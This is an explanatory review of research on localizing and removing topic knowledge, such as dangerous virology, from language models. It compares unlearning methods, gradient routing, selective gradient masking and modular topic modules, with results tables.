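Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces a feed-forward layer with several separate ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If the router sent all virology text to one expert, and sent no other text there, a developer could remove the model's knowledge of virology by deleting that expert.

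Learned routers don't seem to divide text this neatly. Roland and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that text for a given task goes mostly to a few experts, so a model can be adapted to the task by training only those experts further. But another study they cite found that this specialization does not reliably separate subjects. An expert that processes most virology text may also process most text on cell biology, in which case deleting it would damage the model's knowledge of both.

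Researchers have also tried training networks to form clusters of units that interact little with each other. According to Roland and colleagues, this made the parts of the network involved in a task smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialized in particular tasks.

### Why a topic has no compartment of its own

Ordinary training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, not to store subjects separately. If a unit that responds to the names of proteins improves predictions about both viruses and human cells, text on both subjects will shape it.

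Allen-Zhu and Li's storage figures also suggest that facts must share units. In an 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained, each vector has 1,600 numbers, so each feed-forward unit has about 3,200 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, one unit could hold 6,400 bits, or enough for 128 facts of 50 bits each. If each of the model's 153,600 units held only one fact, the model could store far fewer facts than its parameters allow.

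In a simple example of sharing, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024, *Gradient Routing*) trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a short code and reconstruct them from it. A code learned from only half of the digits also held enough information to reconstruct the other half well, presumably because all digits consist of similar lines and curves. Virology and cell biology similarly share many words and ideas.

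A single fact can also depend on many units. Dai and colleagues found groups of units for a fact, and causal tracing usually restores several layers together. If a developer deletes only the units with the strongest effect, others may still support the answer. Models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune it, and Cloud and colleagues suggest this may be because the exact parts involved are hard to find.

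### What happens when developers delete a topic afterwards

Most unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it gets worse on examples of the topic but stays the same on examples of other text. If the two kinds of text use the same units, these goals conflict, and the other text may include too little of an adjacent science to preserve the model's knowledge of it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used three unlearning methods, RMU, RR and ELM. For each method, they averaged the scores from the three settings that best balanced removing the topic with keeping general skills. The table shows how much knowledge the models lost after unlearning with expert-selected text, corrected for chance, taking chance as 25%.

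| Model and method | Dangerous biology (WMDP-Bio) | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 86% | 26% | 41% | 8% |
| Mistral, RR | 93% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Mistral, ELM | 83% | 56% | 51% | 28% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 94% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 3, RR | 91% | 34% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3, ELM | 31% | 11% | 8% | 7% |

In most cases, scores in related subjects fell more than scores for general knowledge. For example, RMU lowered Mistral's score in college biology from 73% to 60%, but its overall MMLU score only from 60% to 57%. The size of the drops varied greatly. RR barely affected Mistral's score in medicine but removed half of Llama 3's above-chance score. The results also depended on which texts were used as examples of the topic. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert-selected text with documents that a language model had picked from web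 collections, RR reduced Mistral's scores in college biology and medicine to the level of guessing.

College biology and college medicine are small parts of MMLU, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the larger losses are not. They show that unlearning can damage an adjacent science much more than the overlap in knowledge makes necessary. RR removed slightly more of the dangerous biology from Mistral than RMU did, and it did far less harm to the rest.

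A model can score low on a topic after unlearning and still have the information in its parameters. Cloud and colleagues cite research suggesting that models learn to bypass unwanted concepts more easily than they remove them from their parameters. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict the subject as well as before, while a model trained without biology articles needed 85 million to reach that level. The unlearned model probably still had much of its biology knowledge in its parameters.

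Unlearning can also remove one fact but leave facts that follow from it. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) arranged facts in economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific examples. The researchers changed facts at different levels in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They asked about each changed fact directly and also asked questions that reversed it or combined it with other facts.

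Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact was near the top of a hierarchy. Unlearning usually changed too little, barely affecting anything beyond the fact itself. This does not necessarily contradict the damage that Zhu and colleagues measured, because they suppressed a whole field, while Luo and colleagues targeted particular facts. Luo and colleagues also used only one editing method and one unlearning method, and both trained models to replace the old answer with a new one.

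### Gradient routing

A topic's knowledge is hard to find after training, so researchers have tried to choose in advance where the model will store it. Training calculates the gradient by working backward through the network from the model's prediction. Gradient routing blocks parts of this calculation depending on the text, so that text on a chosen topic mainly updates parameters reserved for that topic.

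Cloud and colleagues do this with a mask $m$, which is 1 for units that should learn from the current text and 0 for the others. They replace a layer's output $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" leaves a number unchanged but prevents the gradient from passing back through it. The two terms add up to $a$, so the layer's output stays the same. But where the mask is 0, training on the text can't change the parameters that produced that part of the output.

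In one test, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", the gradient could pass back through only one number in each vector in layers 6 to 18. That number came to represent more than the word itself, as the other tokens most closely associated with it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the gradient for any of them. Adding to the number made the model write about California.

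They call this spreading effect absorption. It could make routing useful when a developer can't find every document on a topic, because training on unlabeled text about the topic may update the reserved part even without being routed there.

To test removal, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the total. They added units to some layers, routed tokens from those stories to the new units, deleted the units after training, and then briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this method removed the topic better than any method they compared it with, including filtering out the labeled stories. Routing also worked in a model with 700 million parameters.

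### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some feed-forward units and an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) in every block. Each text's label determines how the text affects the reserved part and the rest of the network.

| Kind of text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
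|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as other text | Shared only | Shared only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model was already trained to predict other text without them, so it should still work normally.

The method calculates the gradient for the whole network and then discards the part that would change the shared parameters. Cloud and colleagues' earlier version blocks the calculation midway, which also alters the updates to other parameters. On Wikipedia, a model trained with their version ended up about as good as a filtered model only 20% of the way through training.

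#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the Wikipedia test, the topic was articles labeled as biology. The researchers treated 10% of the other articles as reliably labeled and the remaining 90% as unlabeled. The table uses compute ratios to compare the resulting model, with its reserved part switched off, to models trained on filtered data. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the wide filter also removed related subjects.

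| Test articles | Gradient masking | Narrow filter | Wide filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General subjects | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The masked model predicted biology even worse than the filtered models did. Filtering leaves any biology that appears in other articles, while gradient masking can move some of it into the reserved part of the network. The masked model also lost some knowledge of related subjects, probably because the part that the researchers switched off held some of what biology shares with medicine and chemistry.

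On general subjects, the drop in performance was equivalent to training with about 6% less compute, although the paper also gives 5%. Some drop is expected because biology text made up 3.7% of the tokens and could not improve the shared parameters. The filtered models did better on these subjects because they had trained more on the remaining articles. Shilov and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

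#### How much unlabeled text leaks into the shared part

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, which let them control how much of the Spanish was unlabeled. In one run, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, but with the reserved part switched off, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. So less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had effectively leaked into the shared part. With filtering, all of the unlabeled text would have trained the model as usual.

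Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. But children's stories in two languages are unusually easy to tell apart, and virology and cell biology might not separate as well.

The researchers also looked at the gradients in a trained model without any masking. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, while the shared parameters received updates of similar strength from both. The size of an update doesn't show what the model learns from it, but the result suggests that a reserved part can specialize without making the rest of the network exclusive to other subjects.

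### Auxiliary modules for several topics

Roland and colleagues wanted one model that a developer could offer with or without several topics. They kept a full-sized feed-forward layer, called the core, in each block and added a small module beside it for each topic. If $E_1$ is the core and the others are modules, the combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. A user approved for virology would get the model with the virology module on and the others off.

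When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The text always updates the module, but in the main experiments it updates the core and the other shared parameters only half of the time. General text always updates the core. A fifth of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on, and the text updates it too. This makes the core less sensitive to whether a module is on.

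In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often topic text updates the shared network, from never to always. With the modules off, the compute ratio for removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. With a topic's module on, the ratio for that topic rose from 0.88 to 1.04, and general text improved from 0.90 to 0.97. Letting topic text update the shared network improves the model overall, but the model then keeps more knowledge of the topic when the module is off.

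The stories illustrate the effect of turning off a topic's module. In one prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The unfiltered model continued with a spaceship and a small green alien. The modular model, with its module for alien encounters off, still wrote fluently but attributed the noise to tiny robots working in the fields.

#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

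The more realistic test used papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in Lisp, which is rarer in the training data than the other programming languages and stood in for a company's private code. The model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each topic. The general text included other scientific papers in the same format, so a better score on virology would reflect knowledge of the subject and not just familiarity with the layout of a paper.

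The modular model performed about as well as separately filtered models on general text, on the topics it kept and on those it removed. Filtering required five training runs, one for each combination of topics the researchers tested. As they gradually turned each topic's module from off to fully on, performance on that topic rose to the unfiltered model's level, while performance on general text did not change.

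The virology module was just as effective when the other three were on, even though the model had never trained with all four on. So at least some knowledge of these topics can be stored in separate modules without much interference.

The table gives compute ratios from three experiments. Adapters are small sets of parameters that the researchers added to a model after training it without the topics.

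| Experiment and method | Removed topics | Kept topics | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, modules | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Children's stories, filtering | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Four real topics, 200 million parameters, modules | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Four real topics, 200 million parameters, adapters | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Half of the text labeled, 400 million parameters, modules | 0.60 | – | 0.96 |
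| Half of the text labeled, 400 million parameters, filtering | 0.85 | – | 0.99 |

With only half of the labels, filtering removed much less knowledge of the topic than the modules did, because it left the unlabeled topic text in the general training data. Roland and colleagues attribute the modules' advantage to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. The results at 200 million parameters come from a single run of each method.

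A removed topic's ratio of 0.69 is much higher than the 0.01 for biology in the Wikipedia test. This does not show that the modules failed, since filtering gave similar results in the stories. The tests also use different texts. Other scientific papers help a model predict a virology paper, but Wikipedia has little else that resembles its biology articles.

#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

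Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, increasing general text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, with the four topics always adding 1%. They kept virology and removed the other three topics. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell for the removed topics but stayed fairly steady for virology and general text. Modules, adapters and filtering all followed this pattern closely. The ratio presumably fell because a larger model learns more that it can only get from the topic's own text.

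The researchers consider the unusually high result for virology at 5 billion parameters an anomaly. In the smaller models, updates from general text mixed with the modules' own updates and weakened them. To compensate, the researchers trained on the topics three or four times as often as their share of the data called for. They fixed the mixing in the largest model but did not reduce the extra training.

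These results all measure loss, so they don't show how many virology questions a model could answer. The researchers also didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### What the size of a reserved part shows

The reserved parts differ greatly in size across these experiments. The table compares the size of each part with the topic's share of the training text. Module sizes are relative to a model without modules.

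| Topic | Reserved in each block | Share of all parameters | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 64 of 2,048 units and 1 of 32 attention heads | 1.8% | 61% |
| Biology | 64 of 4,096 units and 1 of 32 attention heads | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Each of four topics, fully labeled | 640 units beside a core of 6,400 | 6% | 0.25% |
| Each of four topics, half labeled | About 60 units beside a core of 4,600 | 0.7% | 0.25% |

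None of these sizes is a measured minimum. The modules a tenth as wide as the core are probably much larger than they need to be for storage. Each has 49.2 million parameters, which at 2 bits per parameter could hold almost two million facts of 50 bits. Filling a module would require a new fact every 20 tokens in the 40 million tokens on its topic, and the model would have to learn each one from very few repetitions.

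The part of the network reserved for biology may have been too small. The model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15 even before Shilov and colleagues switched that part off. The shared parameters could not learn from biology articles, and the reserved ones did not learn the subject well by themselves. When the reserved part had 256 units and training on biology articles could also update some shared parameters, the ratio was 0.70 before the part was switched off and 0.12 afterwards. Both the size and the training rule had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them had limited the model.

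A low score with the reserved part off therefore doesn't show that this part was big enough to hold the topic. To find the smallest sufficient size, an experimenter would have to shrink the reserved part step by step, keep everything else the same, and measure performance with it both on and off. Roland and colleagues used much smaller modules in the test with half of the labels, and found this necessary for good results, but they also changed the labeling and the size of the model in that test.

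Even the smallest sufficient module would not contain everything a model uses to predict text on a topic. Roland and colleagues also tested an earlier design, DEMix, which gives each topic an expert of equal size but has no large core. On children's stories, its compute ratio was 0.18 for the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.95 for modules attached to a core. Each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories. A module for virology can be small because the core already contains the English, the chemistry and much of the biology.
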